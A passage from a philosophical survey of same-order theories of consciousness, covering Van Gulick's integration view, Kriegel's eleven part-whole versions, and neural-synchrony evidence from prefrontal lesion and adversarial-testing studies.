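Kidd considers the reply that the man does feel his jealousy and merely fails to recognise it as jealousy. Something like this surely happens, since people often feel agitated around somebody without knowing why. Kidd answers that the reply wouldn't help with other cases Weisberg mentions. These include masked priming, in which a word flashed too briefly for anyone to notice still affects how people respond to the next one, and chronic pain that a person is not always aware of. Masked words are a poor example, because their effects are usually slight and short-lived, and workspace theorists cite them as a standard case of information that fails to reach the workspace. Chronic pain is harder to dismiss, because it can worsen a person's mood, posture and concentration for a whole afternoon while she is absorbed in her work and unaware of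 it.

Van Gulick would do better to deny that the jealousy is globally integrated. Having many effects is different from belonging to a single state whose parts all have access to one another. Low blood sugar can affect a person's mood, judgement and heartbeat, but nobody would say the brain has broadcast the information that his blood sugar is low. The jealous man can't mention his jealousy, weigh it against his other reasons, or decide to make allowances for it. His jealousy affects several systems without giving them a content they could use together.

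Van Gulick has to explain what the man's jealousy lacks without adopting a rival theory. If the jealousy is unconscious because the man doesn't know that he is jealous, then what it lacks looks like Rosenthal's higher-order thought. If it is unconscious because its content isn't generally available for reasoning and speech, then ordinary workspace theory is enough, and implicit self-awareness adds nothing. Van Gulick's best option is probably to appeal to the model of the self that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. The jealousy influences how the man sees his colleague but isn't part of how he represents himself and his situation, whereas the kettle's whistle is part of how the woman represents hers. This answer would be distinctive and would also explain why the man is so surprised when a friend points out his jealousy.

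Carruthers has an example that makes even this answer less secure. He imagines discovering in the middle of an argument that he is a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He has been calling utilitarians "we" and getting angry when people attack them, although he would have denied being one. His anger suggests that his mind already represented him as holding this belief, but the belief was not conscious. Carruthers concludes that a long-standing belief is conscious only if it tends to cause conscious thoughts with the same content.

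Van Gulick could similarly say that his theory is about mental events, such as hearing a whistle, and not about lasting attitudes. That deals with the belief in utilitarianism, but less well with the jealousy, which may last for months and is also making the man's heart beat faster now.

Kidd concludes more generally that Van Gulick's theory can be read in two ways. On the first reading, integration alone makes a state conscious. This gives up on explaining consciousness in terms of representation, and the jealousy case counts directly against it unless Van Gulick can show that the jealousy is not integrated. On the second, a state is conscious because of a special kind of self-awareness that only some integrated states have. The jealousy could then lack this self-awareness, but Van Gulick would have to say what makes it special. If its only distinguishing feature is that it makes states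 conscious, the theory explains nothing.

### Being available and being conscious

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, because it concerns what would happen to the glass in certain circumstances. Being cracked, by contrast, is a condition the glass is actually in, which philosophers call a categorical property. Consciousness seems more like being cracked. When the woman hears the kettle, something is happening to her, and it would be strange if this were only a matter of what her mind would do if some system used the sound.

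Mark Rowlands, and later David Jehle and Kriegel, used this argument against Carruthers. Picciuto takes global availability to be a disposition too, so he also applies the argument to Van Gulick. Hill's position in *Perceptual experience* (2022) fits well with the objection. He holds that phenomenal consciousness is the categorical base of our ability to introspect experiences and use them, much as the structure of the glass is the base of its fragility. A perception would then be available because it is conscious, and Van Gulick and Carruthers would have the explanation backwards.

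Rosenthal's own objection is that mere dispositions do not make anyone aware of anything. An example from Dennett might answer it. Most people know that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, and in one sense are aware of it, although they have never thought about it. But a theory of consciousness needs a different kind of awareness, because there is nothing it is like to know this about zebras before somebody brings it up.

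Carruthers's own reply is better. A person who hears that the afternoon will be cold and wet believes this conjunction before she infers that it will be wet. She couldn't have the belief without being disposed to make such inferences, but she actually has it, and it can explain why she makes them. Similarly, a perception of red actually has the content *seems red* before the perceiver thinks about the experience, and this content can explain why she then thinks, "What a vivid red!" The disposition helps determine what the perception represents, and the perception is conscious because it actually represents that content.

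This answers the charge that nothing has happened to the perception, but anyone convinced by the original objection will probably ask why a content that depends on unused abilities should make an experience feel like anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same question arises for every theory that explains consciousness by causal role and content, including first-order theories such as Michael Tye's, on which a conscious perception must be poised to affect belief. The objection is therefore no more of a problem for Van Gulick than for most of his rivals, although it may be a good objection to all of them.

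Van Gulick also has a reply that Carruthers lacks. Recruitment is an actual process, and at the end of it M◊ is interacting with other parts of M, not merely able to. Once the woman has heard the kettle, her memory of filling it and her sense of where the kitchen is are already active. The state is also available for further uses, but Van Gulick can treat this availability as a result of the organisation that makes the state conscious, which is close to what Hill recommends.

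The reply works for integration but less well for self-awareness. On teleosemantics, a process is implicitly meta-intentional because of how it adapted in the past. Two brains could then have the same organisation and activity at a given moment, but only one would contain self-aware states, because only one had the right history. If consciousness depends on self-awareness, then whether somebody is having an experience now depends partly on events that ended long before it began. Van Gulick could avoid this by tying content to present use, as Carruthers does, but he would then need Carruthers's reply about dispositions as well as his own.

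### Adding metacognition to the workspace

More recent work offers a way to explain the self-awareness of a global state more concretely. In 2019 Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith argued that a global workspace needs metacognition, the monitoring or evaluation of one's own mental processes. A workspace brings together information from systems that may disagree. If the woman hears a whistle but can see through the doorway that the kettle is switched off, her brain has to weigh hearing against sight. Shea and Frith proposed that a broadcast representation carries an estimate of confidence along with its content, so that the systems that receive it can adjust how much they rely on it.

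Van Gulick later combined his view with the global neuronal workspace theory, a version of Baars's theory that attributes broadcasting to long-range connections between brain areas. He argues that implicit self-awareness pervades the states that form in the workspace. Estimates of confidence would be a good example, because they occur inside the global state, they concern the subject's own representations, and the brain can use them without forming a thought such as "I am hearing a whistle". They might also help to explain why people with blindsight have so little confidence in their correct guesses.

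A first-order theorist can object that an estimate of confidence is about the world, because it represents how likely it is that the kettle is whistling. To show that the estimate is about the auditory state, we would need evidence that the brain tracks how reliable its hearing is separately from how probable the whistle is. For instance, it might give less weight to what it hears in a noisy room even when the kettle is almost certainly boiling. If brains do this, one part of the global state monitors another, and Van Gulick's M does have an M\*.

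## Kriegel's catalogue of part-whole structures, 2006 and 2007

Gennaro and Van Gulick both place a person's awareness of her experience inside the experience, but they arrange the parts differently, and other philosophers have proposed more arrangements. Kriegel sorted these proposals in a 2006 book chapter and published a revised version in 2007. He lists eleven versions of what he calls the same-order monitoring theory, in which monitoring a mental state means representing it. All eleven share Rosenthal's view that people monitor their conscious states, but in each version the conscious state and the awareness of it are either identical or related as part and whole.

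Versions 3, 5 and 7 are each only the claim that one or another of the simpler versions is true. This makes them less likely to be false, but Kriegel finds them unhelpful because he expects all conscious states to share one underlying structure. The other eight versions are definite proposals.

### Four basic arrangements

A swimmer wading into the sea has a sensation of cold and is aware of having it. Her awareness could be her whole conscious state or only a part of it, and what she is aware of could also be the whole state or only a part. These choices give four arrangements.

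In version 1, the awareness and its object are both the whole state. The swimmer is in a single state that represents both the cold and itself. Kriegel attributes this view to Brentano and probably Aristotle, and among recent philosophers to Victor Caston, Keith Hossack, Kenneth Williford, Andrew Brook and Paul Raymont. He defended it himself in a 2003 paper, but later raised the familiar objection that a state cannot cause itself.

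In version 2, the awareness is only a part of the conscious state but is still about the whole. Kriegel means what he calls a logical part, as opposed to a part in space or time, such as the wheel of a car or the chorus of a song. His example is being glad that the weather is nice. Nobody can be glad about this without believing it, but the belief is included in being glad and is not a second mental act alongside it. In the same way, the swimmer's experience would already include her awareness of it.

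Brentano may belong under version 2 rather than version 1. According to Mulligan and Smith's *Franz Brentano on the Ontology of Mind* (1985), Brentano's Vienna lectures of 1890–91 treat the inner perception of an act of seeing or hearing as a part of that act. Kriegel lists Gennaro, Van Gulick and some of his own papers under version 2. He thinks version 2 has the same trouble with causation as version 1, since a whole cannot cause its own logical part.

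Version 4 avoids this trouble by making the awareness and its object two different parts. The swimmer's conscious state, M, consists of her sensation of cold, M◊, and her awareness of that sensation, M*. M◊ can cause M*. Gennaro is the clearest defender of this version, which fits his definition better than version 2 does because his M* is about M◊ rather than M. Kriegel objects that version 4 may differ from Rosenthal's theory only in wording.

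Version 6 reverses version 2, so that the sensation is a part of the awareness. Bernard Kobes proposed something like this in 1995, when he required a conscious first-order state to be part of the higher-order thought for as long as the state is conscious. Richard Fumerton defended a similar view in conversation with Kriegel, who finds it unmotivated. When the swimmer attends to the water, her awareness of the sensation seems to be a small part of her experience, so it would be odd if that awareness contained the rest. Kriegel allows that the structure may suit introspection, in which the swimmer concentrates on the sensation itself. He also objects that version 6 would make every conscious state a second-order state.

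That last objection depends on which of the two states is conscious, and Kriegel is not consistent about this. In his formula for version 6, the contained state, the sensation, is conscious. When he later compares the versions, he treats the containing state as the conscious one. Conscious life would consist of second-order states only on this second reading. Defenders of the quotational theories, which developed this arrangement further, have to choose between the two readings.

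### Improving on version 4

Kriegel thinks version 4 is the most promising of the four because it is the only one that is easy to combine with a causal theory of representation. He considers two additions to make it differ in substance from Rosenthal's theory.

The first produces version 8, on which M* represents the whole of M by representing M◊. The swimmer would then be aware of her whole experience by being aware of her sensation. Kriegel does not name anyone who holds this version by itself, and he lists four difficulties with it. It needs an account of the difference between direct and indirect representation. It is unclear how the idea applies to states, which, unlike a cabinet, have no front that could stand in for the rest. Some fact must also make one representation of M◊ represent M as well, when another does not. Finally, whatever M* represents only indirectly might not show up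 in the swimmer's experience, which would make it irrelevant to what her experience is like.

The second addition specifies what kind of whole M is. In version 9, M is a mere sum, which exists whenever M◊ and M* both exist. Kriegel assigns this version to Gennaro, who protests that his M is a complex. In version 10, which Kriegel assigns to Van Gulick and himself, M is a complex. Kidd describes the resulting dependence as one-sided, because M◊ and M* can each exist without the other, but M cannot exist without both of them and the relation between them.

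Like Gennaro's view, version 10 seems to break the transitivity principle, because M* represents only M◊ and the swimmer need not be aware of M. Kriegel does not dwell on this drawback. Version 10 avoids the problems of self-representation because nothing in it represents itself, not even indirectly.

This makes version 11, which combines versions 8 and 10, important despite its place at the end of the list. It keeps the complex and adds that M* represents M by representing M◊, so the swimmer is again aware of the state that is conscious. Kriegel says that version 11 would be promising if someone could solve the problems with version 8. He also suggests that the two halves support each other, since representing a part may count as representing the whole only when the whole is a complex.

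The table gives the formulas in a common notation. On each version, a state M is conscious if and only if it meets the condition in the second column. For version 6, I follow the reading on which the containing state is conscious. The third column leaves out Kriegel's own views on the versions, which changed.

| Version | Condition | Other defenders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M represents itself, so M* = M | Brentano, Caston, Hossack, Williford, Brook and Raymont | No state can cause itself |
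| 2 | M* is a proper part of M and represents M | Gennaro, Van Gulick | A whole cannot cause its own logical part |
| 4 | M* and M◊ are proper parts of M, and M* represents M◊ | Gennaro | May differ from Rosenthal only in words |
| 6 | M◊ is a proper part of M*, M* represents M◊, and M = M* | Kobes, Fumerton | Does not fit ordinary experience |
| 8 | As in 4, and M* represents M by representing M◊ | None named | Indirect representation needs explaining |
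| 9 | As in 4, and M is a mere sum | Gennaro, who disputes this | Some unconscious states seem to qualify |
| 10 | As in 4, and M is a complex | Van Gulick | Logical parthood needs explaining |
| 11 | As in 8 and 10 together | None named | Inherits the difficulties of 8 |

Two theories, Carruthers's dual-content theory and Robert Lurz's, do not fit anywhere in the table. Lurz thinks that a conscious state comes with a representation of what the state represents, not of the state itself. On his view, the swimmer would be aware of the content *that the water is cold* as something she represents, without being aware of the sensation that represents it.

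### What makes a whole a complex

Kriegel gives a test for whether a relation between parts makes their whole a complex:

1. The whole could not exist, or be the particular whole it is, unless the relation held.
2. Each part could exist, and be the particular thing it is, even if the relation did not hold.

He adds in a note that the relation must be more than one of place or time.

Marriage passes this test. A married couple exists only while the marriage lasts, but both people can survive a divorce. Being sisters meets the first condition but not the second. A pair of sisters also depends on the relation between them, but neither woman could have been the same person with different parents, so they cannot stop being sisters while both are alive.

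Kriegel thinks that representation is like the relation of being sisters, so he denies that it can make Gennaro's M a complex. The swimmer's thought that she feels cold would be a different thought if it were about her hunger, so representation fails the second condition.

This argument assumes that we identify a thought by its content. We could also identify it by its vehicle, the pattern of brain activity that carries the content. That pattern could presumably have meant something else if the brain had used it differently. If M* is the pattern, it can survive without representing M◊. Representation then passes the test, and version 9 becomes a form of version 10.

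Gennaro would gain little from this, however. Rosenthal also requires the thought to represent the sensation, so his pair of states would become a complex too. Causation raises the same problem. It passes the test even if we identify thoughts by their content, because the swimmer's sensation and her thought could both exist without the one causing the other, and causation is more than a relation of place or time. But some statements of higher-order thought theory already require the first-order state to cause the thought about it. Being a complex is therefore not enough to distinguish M from Rosenthal's pair of states. The relation that makes M a complex must also be one that his theory does not require.

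Kriegel has such a relation in mind. He believes that a real mental process integrates M◊ and M* into one state, and Rosenthal's theory doesn't require any such process. He also expects the integrated state to have effects that the two states would not have if they merely occurred side by side. If it does, experiments could distinguish version 10 from version 9 and from Rosenthal's theory. But this difference comes from the process he proposes, not from the test for a complex.

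### The reflective blindsighter

Kriegel also prefers version 10 to version 9 because of a thought experiment in Charles Siewert's book *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998). Experimenters usually have to ask people with blindsight to guess what is in front of them. Siewert imagines a woman with blindsight who can prompt herself. When an X appears in the blind part of her visual field, she judges that an X is there without visually experiencing it. She can also reflect on such judgements, so she is a reflective blindsighter.

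Kriegel first describes her as making second-order judgements about her own judgements, and then speaks as if they were about her perception. Only judgements about her perception would satisfy version 9, so to turn the case into an objection to that version, suppose that she also thinks, "I am perceiving an X." Her visual system has registered the X, and this perception is M◊. Her thought about the perception is M*. Both exist, so their sum exists, and version 9 implies that she is in a conscious state made up of the perception and the thought. But her perception of the X is unconscious.

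Version 10 gives the right answer if no process has integrated her perception with her thought about it, and Kriegel assumes that none has. He allows that her judgement that there is an X and her judgement about that judgement may form a complex. This seems sensible, because she consciously thinks that there is an X, even though she does not consciously see one.

Gennaro can reply that Kriegel's formula for version 4 requires an "appropriate" representation of M◊, while the formula for version 9 requires only a representation. If we add "appropriate" to the second formula, the blindsighter may no longer satisfy it. Perhaps she knows about her condition and consciously infers from the accuracy of her guesses that she must be perceiving something. Rosenthal already excludes thoughts that come from conscious inference, and Gennaro could do the same, since he too requires a suitable thought.

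The case is therefore a serious problem for version 9 only if the thought about her perception comes to her without conscious inference. In that form it is just as serious for Rosenthal, and Siewert intended it to challenge a wide range of theories. Metapsychology's review of *The Significance of Consciousness* reports his claim that theories which identify consciousness with higher-order awareness have to reject the thought experiment, and that they neglect phenomenal consciousness as a result.

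While he still held his dual-content theory, Carruthers accepted that someone might have spontaneous blindsight by relying on unconscious cues from her own behaviour. Her eyes might turn slightly towards the X, for example, and prompt her judgement without her noticing the movement. But he denied that spontaneous blindsight could occur without any such mechanism. In *Spontaneous Blindsight and Immediate Availability* (2001), Siewert replies that we can conceive of blindsight without cues, and that ordinary conscious vision might itself turn out to depend on them.

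Kriegel's argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because the kind of blindsight that Carruthers accepts is enough for it. If unnoticed cues lead the woman to think that she is perceiving an X, she still has a perception and an apparently direct thought about it, but she sees nothing consciously. The cues also help explain why the perception and the thought are not integrated, since the thought is linked to the perception through her eye movements.

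A similar case can be raised against version 10, though. We can suppose that the relevant process does integrate the woman's thought with her perception, but that she still has no visual experience of the X. If the original woman is conceivable, it is hard to see why this one isn't. Kriegel would have to say that she is impossible even if we seem able to imagine her, and Rosenthal can say the same about the original woman. So the thought experiment favours version 10 over version 9 only if we trust what we seem able to imagine in the original case but not in the changed one.

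### How clear logical parthood is

From version 2 onwards, the catalogue relies on logical parts. Kriegel concedes that the notion is hard to analyse and leaves that task to later work, but he thinks the example of gladness shows that the notion makes sense for mental states.

The example shows that nobody can be glad that the weather is nice without believing that it is, but it does not show that the belief is part of the gladness. One thing can require another without containing it. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, yet the rain is not part of the knowledge. To show that the belief is a part of the gladness, we would want to know what the other parts are. Olson (2017), in *Properties as parts of ordinary objects*, lists among the usual marks of parthood that a whole with a part smaller than itself must have another part that does not overlap the first. Perhaps the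 rest of the gladness is a feeling of pleasure that the belief produces. In that case, gladness is a complex of two states in a fairly ordinary sense, and the word "logical" adds nothing. If there is no other part, it is doubtful that the belief is a part at all.

The literature that Kriegel cites does not make the notion much clearer. As Mulligan and Smith explain, Brentano distinguished several ways in which a mental act can have parts. A person who wants an apple must have the idea of an apple, but the idea can remain after the desire has gone, so the idea is a separable part, though only in one direction. Brentano reserved the term "logical part" for something else, such as the element of colour in blue, which nobody can remove while leaving the rest of the blueness behind.

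By this standard, the belief in Kriegel's example is a separable part and not a logical one. A farmer who was glad of the fine weather may stop being glad when his crops begin to wilt but still believe that the weather is fine. Mulligan and Smith also admit that talk of parts is difficult to understand in the case of colour and blue. The relation may simply reflect a connection between two concepts.

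Kriegel relies mainly on L. A. Paul's *Logical parts* (2002) for a theory of logical parts, but Paul is discussing yet another kind of part. She argues that objects are composed of their properties, so that a red cup has redness as a part. Kriegel uses a hard-boiled egg to show that one logical part can cause another, and Paul's account fits this example because hardness and being boiled are properties of the egg. But the swimmer's sensation is a mental state with properties of its own, not a property of her experience in the way that hardness is a property of an egg.

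Paul's theory would also have strange results if applied to mental states. A short critique, *L.A. Paul's logical parts*, points out that a cup has molecules as parts and that each molecule is tiny. If being tiny is a part of each molecule, and parts of parts are parts of the whole, then being tiny is a part of the cup, and the cup should be tiny. The same reasoning applies to Gennaro's M, which has the unconscious state M* as a part. Being unconscious would be a part of M*, and therefore of M, so M would be unconscious too. A defender could avoid this by treating having a property as a different relation from ordinary parthood, but then a theory of properties would tell us little about how one mental state can contain another.

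Version 10 needs none of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mereology (the theory of parts and wholes), the theory sets no limit on what kinds of thing can have parts, and events and propositions are among those that do. The swimmer's conscious state can have a sensation and an awareness as parts in the same sense that a conversation can have a question and an answer. The sensation and the awareness do not overlap, and the whole depends on both. In Brentano's classification, they would be separable in both directions, like simultaneous seeing and hearing.

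With this simpler notion, Kriegel can no longer use the gladness example to describe how closely the swimmer's awareness belongs to her sensation. He wanted to say that the awareness is not an extra mental act. But in version 10 it is extra to the sensation, as it is for Rosenthal, because the sensation could occur without it. Only the process that integrates the two can make them a single state.

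## Cross-order integration and neural binding, from 2003

Kriegel's preferred part-whole theory depends on a real process that unites a perception with the subject's awareness of it. He and higher-order theorists disagree over whether a state carries its higher-order content itself or a separate vehicle carries it. In *Consciousness, higher-order content, and the individuation of vehicles*, Kriegel (2003) had already argued that this dispute is smaller and more empirical than it first seems. He then proposed how a brain might turn two vehicles into one, and called the process cross-order integration because it joins representations of different orders.

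### From two states to one

On Kriegel's account, when a boy looks at a red balloon, his visual system first forms an unconscious state, M◊, that represents red. His brain then forms an initially separate state, M*, that represents M◊. The boy consciously sees red only once a cognitive process integrates the two into a single state, M. In Picciuto's reconstruction of the timing, M◊ must still be active when M* forms, because the two bind by being active at nearly the same moment.

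Kriegel counts as integration any process in which a single state supersedes two separate states and encompasses them both. In one of his examples, someone who believes that a wall is white and believes that it is rectangular may consciously infer that it is white and rectangular. In the other, the brain combines the sight and sound of a passing car into one representation of the car without any conscious inference. Kriegel thinks cross-order integration is probably a different process from either of these, but he sees no reason to think these are the only kinds of integration a mind can perform.

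"Supersedes" is an awkward word here because it suggests that M replaces M◊ and M*. If it did, they would no longer exist to be its parts, and M would be a new state with a complicated history. Kriegel needs them to remain as parts of M, as the belief that the wall is white remains after the inference.

M◊ determines what the boy's experience is like, for instance that it is of red and not of green, and M* makes him aware of having it. Kriegel doesn't think there is anything it is like to be in M◊ before integration, so he says that it has only "schmalitative" character until it becomes part of M, when it acquires qualitative character.

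This division of roles guided Kriegel's search for the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with being conscious. According to Closer To Truth's *Kriegel’s Cross-Order Self-Representation*, he complained that most proposed correlates don't explain why that activity, rather than some other, goes with experience. He therefore started from his theory of consciousness and asked what in the brain would fit it. On his account, M* and its integration with M◊ make up the correlate of consciousness as such, while M◊ determines what the person is conscious of.

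### Binding by synchrony

Suppose the boy also sees a green kite moving right while the balloon moves left. Different areas of his visual cortex specialise in colour, shape and motion. Together they register red, green, a round shape, a diamond shape, leftward motion and rightward motion. But this list would be the same if the balloon were green and the kite red. The brain must also represent which features go together, and explaining how it does so is called the binding problem.

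In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg suggested that the brain uses the timing of neural activity to represent which features belong to the same object. On his account, the neurons that respond to red, roundness and leftward motion fire within a few milliseconds of one another, while the neurons that respond to the kite's features fire together at slightly different moments. The idea is attractive because the brain doesn't need a special neuron for every combination of features it might meet, since the same neurons can fire in time with different groups.

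Kriegel (2007), in *A cross-order integration hypothesis for the neural correlate of consciousness*, extended this mechanism from features of the world to representations of different orders. M◊ might be activity in V4, an area of visual cortex important for colour, where damage can leave a person seeing only in shades of grey. M* might be activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, where several higher-order theorists expect to find representations of perceptual states. V4 fires in a pattern that represents red, and the prefrontal cortex fires in a pattern that represents V4's firing. If the two patterns are synchronised, the boy consciously sees red.

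However, synchrony would have to play a new role here. When it binds features, it represents red and round as belonging to one object. But the boy's redness representation is about the balloon, whereas M* is about a state in his own head. If synchrony between V4 and the prefrontal cortex meant what it means within the visual system, the boy's brain would be representing the balloon as a visual state. So Kriegel has good reason to say that cross-order integration is probably not feature binding. Evidence for binding by synchrony therefore supports his hypothesis only indirectly, by showing that brains can use timing to unite activity in distant places.

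Kriegel also treats synchrony as just one way a brain might achieve integration. If experiments ruled it out, he could keep the general theory and look for another mechanism, but he would then have no specific process to cite when critics ask what makes M one state.

### What the hypothesis predicts

In the crucial case, V4 represents red and the prefrontal cortex represents V4's activity, but the two are not synchronised or integrated in any other way. Rosenthal should predict that the boy consciously sees red, and Kriegel should predict that he does not.

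If synchrony is the relation that makes M a complex, M would last only as long as the synchrony. So if the boy watches the balloon for ten seconds, V4 and the prefrontal cortex should stay synchronized for about that long. Kriegel could say instead that a brief burst of synchrony creates the complex and something else maintains it, but he would have to say what that something is.

The crucial experiment would be hard to run, even with a way to disrupt synchrony at will. The boy would still have a representation of himself as seeing red, the kind of state that normally leads people to say they see red. If he did say so, Rosenthal would believe him and Kriegel would have to call his sincere report false. If he said he saw nothing, Rosenthal could reply that the disruption had destroyed the higher-order thought or cut it off from speech. To settle the matter, experimenters would need a way to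 detect M* that did not depend on what the boy said.

The ability to report might be one of the extra effects that Kriegel expects integration to have. But a missing report would support him only if the experimenters could show that M* was still present. Existing experiments do not establish this, so they test the assumptions of the hypothesis one at a time.

### Whether synchrony binds features

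Early support for von der Malsburg's idea came from a 1989 study in which Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and their colleagues recorded from pairs of sites in the visual cortex of cats. The sites fired in close synchrony when a single long bar swept across the parts of the visual field they responded to. The synchrony was weaker when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and it disappeared when the bars moved in opposite directions. We would expect this pattern if synchrony marked things that belong together.

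Later results were less favourable. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys two overlapping striped patterns, which can look like either one moving surface or two surfaces sliding over each other. In 2003 they reported that synchrony between neurons in a motion area did not depend on which of these the display favoured. Picciuto still described binding by synchrony as widely accepted in 2011, but it is now one contested hypothesis among several. In 2023 Pieter Roelfsema argued that the brain binds features by making the neurons that represent them fire more strongly, and that these neurons do not need to synchronise.

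If Roelfsema is right, Kriegel loses his model for the mechanism, but synchrony between distant brain regions might still have another role. In 2007 Lucia Melloni, Singer and others recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at words, some of which a mask made invisible. Visible and invisible words produced similar increases in fast local rhythms, known as gamma oscillations, but only the visible words produced brief gamma synchrony between widely separated regions.

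This is probably the most encouraging human result for Kriegel, because seen and unseen stimuli produced similar local activity but different coordination. But it does not show that any of the synchronised activity represented other activity. Workspace theorists also expect distant regions to coordinate when the brain broadcasts a word. Melloni and Singer later developed a theory that ties consciousness to large-scale synchrony in general, as Closer To Truth's *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony* describes. The synchrony was also brief, which fits a broadcast better than a union that must last as long as the experience.

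### What prefrontal damage does to experience

If M* is in the prefrontal cortex, damage there should sometimes remove both M* and the experience. Hakwan Lau, Rosenthal and others have cited studies in which damage or magnetic stimulation seems to impair conscious vision. *Underwhelming force* (Kozuch 2021) finds these impairments too small to support any higher-order theory.

Kozuch first works out what such theories should predict. At any moment a person sees colours, shapes, distances and movements at a great many places in the visual field, and each needs a higher-order representation, or a part of a very complex one. Someone who lost even a tenth of her higher-order representations would therefore lose a large number of conscious visual states. Her visual field would have gaps resembling patches of blindness or an inability to see colour or motion. Prefrontal neurons tend to take part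 in many different representations at different times, so the gaps might also move from moment to moment.

The studies report nothing like this. In one, by Antoine Del Cul and colleagues, participants briefly saw a target and then a mask that could hide it. Patients with prefrontal damage reported seeing the target only when the gap between target and mask was about 20 milliseconds longer than other people needed. Kozuch calculates that the patients lacked at most two conscious states, representing the target's shape and category. They apparently saw the mask and the background normally.

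In another, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Participants then rated a masked square and triangle as less clear. Kozuch replies that even if they failed to see these shapes, they saw the stars that masked them, so the content of their experience changed but no region of it went missing. In a study by Stephen Fleming and colleagues, patients with damage further forward were worse at judging how confident to be about which of two circles contained more dots, but they showed no sign of having stopped seeing the dots.

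Higher-order theorists can reply that other parts of the brain take over after an injury, as Kriegel has suggested. The flexibility of prefrontal neurons might make this easier. Kozuch answers that adults rarely recover completely from brain damage, and that the patients in Fleming's study plainly had not, since their confidence judgements were still impaired. He does not claim that the studies refute higher-order theories, because the studies may not cover every part of the prefrontal cortex that could produce higher-order representations. Kozuch had drawn a stronger conclusion in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness* (2013), where he argued that the evidence from prefrontal damage counts against these theories.

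Dreams add to the difficulty because they are conscious experiences, yet the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is less active during dreaming sleep, as Miguel Ángel Sebastián has pointed out. Kriegel could reply that the remaining activity is enough. But Koch, Massimini and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, conclude that the correlates of specific experiences lie mainly towards the back of the cortex, and that the frontal and parietal network is more involved in task monitoring and reporting. Michel and Morales, however, in *Minority Reports*, defend prefrontal theories against the charge that prefrontal activity reflects only the need to report.

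These findings bear only on the part of Kriegel's hypothesis that he shares with Lau and Rosenthal, which is where M* is located. They don't show whether M* has to be integrated with M◊, because none of these experiments measured whether the remaining prefrontal activity was synchronized with activity in visual areas. Kriegel and Rosenthal could explain Del Cul's result equally well. Kriegel could say that synchrony comes in degrees, so a patient whose M* joined M◊ less reliably might need slightly better viewing conditions to see the target, without having any gaps in her visual field. Rosenthal could say that a higher-order thought that formed less reliably would have the same effect.

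Kriegel could also follow Gennaro and look for M* outside the prefrontal cortex. Most of this evidence would then no longer count against his theory, but he would have to give up the specific claim that made the theory testable.

### Measuring synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas

The largest relevant measurements come from the Cogitate Consortium's test of two other theories, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had recordings of the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance what results would count against them, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

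Participants saw easily visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for a few specified targets. Workspace theorists predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas that respond to a picture's category, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters place the relevant network at the back of the cortex. They predicted synchrony there for as long as the picture was visible.

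The workspace prediction matters more for Kriegel because it concerns the same kind of connection as his example of V4 and the prefrontal cortex. When the boy sees a face, M◊ is a state of his face-selective areas, and M* should synchronise with it. The researchers mainly measured whether the peaks and troughs of one signal's rhythm kept a constant relation to those of another.

The electrode recordings showed no synchrony of this kind between the prefrontal cortex and either face-selective or object-selective sites in the predicted period. The data were between about 2.6 and 5.3 times more likely if there was no such effect than if there was one, which is modest evidence for its absence. The magnetic recordings did show synchrony between face-selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, but it came early and involved only slower rhythms. It arose mostly because both areas responded when the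 picture appeared, which can synchronize two areas even if they aren't connected.

A second, exploratory measure gave a more positive result. It tracked whether the strength of two signals rose and fell together after the direct response to the picture was removed. The electrodes showed this link between the prefrontal cortex and both face-selective and object-selective sites in the period that workspace theorists had predicted. For faces, the prefrontal sites were in the inferior frontal gyrus, below the region in Kriegel's example. Functional MRI also linked a face-selective area to that gyrus, but showed no similar link for object-selective areas.

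Ferrante and colleagues used only visible pictures, so they could not test whether synchrony distinguishes seeing from not seeing, but they could provide evidence against the claim that it is necessary for seeing. If every moment of visual experience requires synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas, the synchrony should have lasted as long as the pictures were in clear view. Neither measure found that it did. This counts against the simplest version of Kriegel's hypothesis, in which synchronous firing holds the mental state M together from beginning to end.

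This result is only weak evidence against the account, though. Estimates of rhythm from such large groups of neurons are noisy, and the electrodes sampled only a small part of each brain. If M* involves a few thousand scattered neurons, the recordings could easily have missed them. The analysis also looked for synchrony that was stronger for one category of picture than for another, so it would have missed a link that was equally strong for both. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the study's most important lesson is about the limits of such measurements. Recordings from single neurons would help. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more freely.

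The study's best-known findings are much less relevant to Kriegel, because they concern two predictions that cross-order integration does not imply. Workspace theorists had expected a second burst of prefrontal activity when each picture disappeared, but it did not occur. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex, and its absence was a problem for the theory.

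The researchers could also tell from prefrontal activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way a face was turned, although participants could obviously see this. Ferrante and colleagues say this is a problem for higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, but not for those on which it only makes content represented elsewhere conscious. Kozuch puts Kriegel's 2007 hypothesis in the second group. On such a view, M* only has to refer to M◊, not copy everything in it, as someone can point to a painting without describing it.

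Even if prefrontal activity only points to a visual state, it must point to a particular one. If that activity is the same whether a face is turned left or right, something else must determine which visual state it is about, and synchrony is an obvious candidate.

### Whether synchrony could make one state represent another

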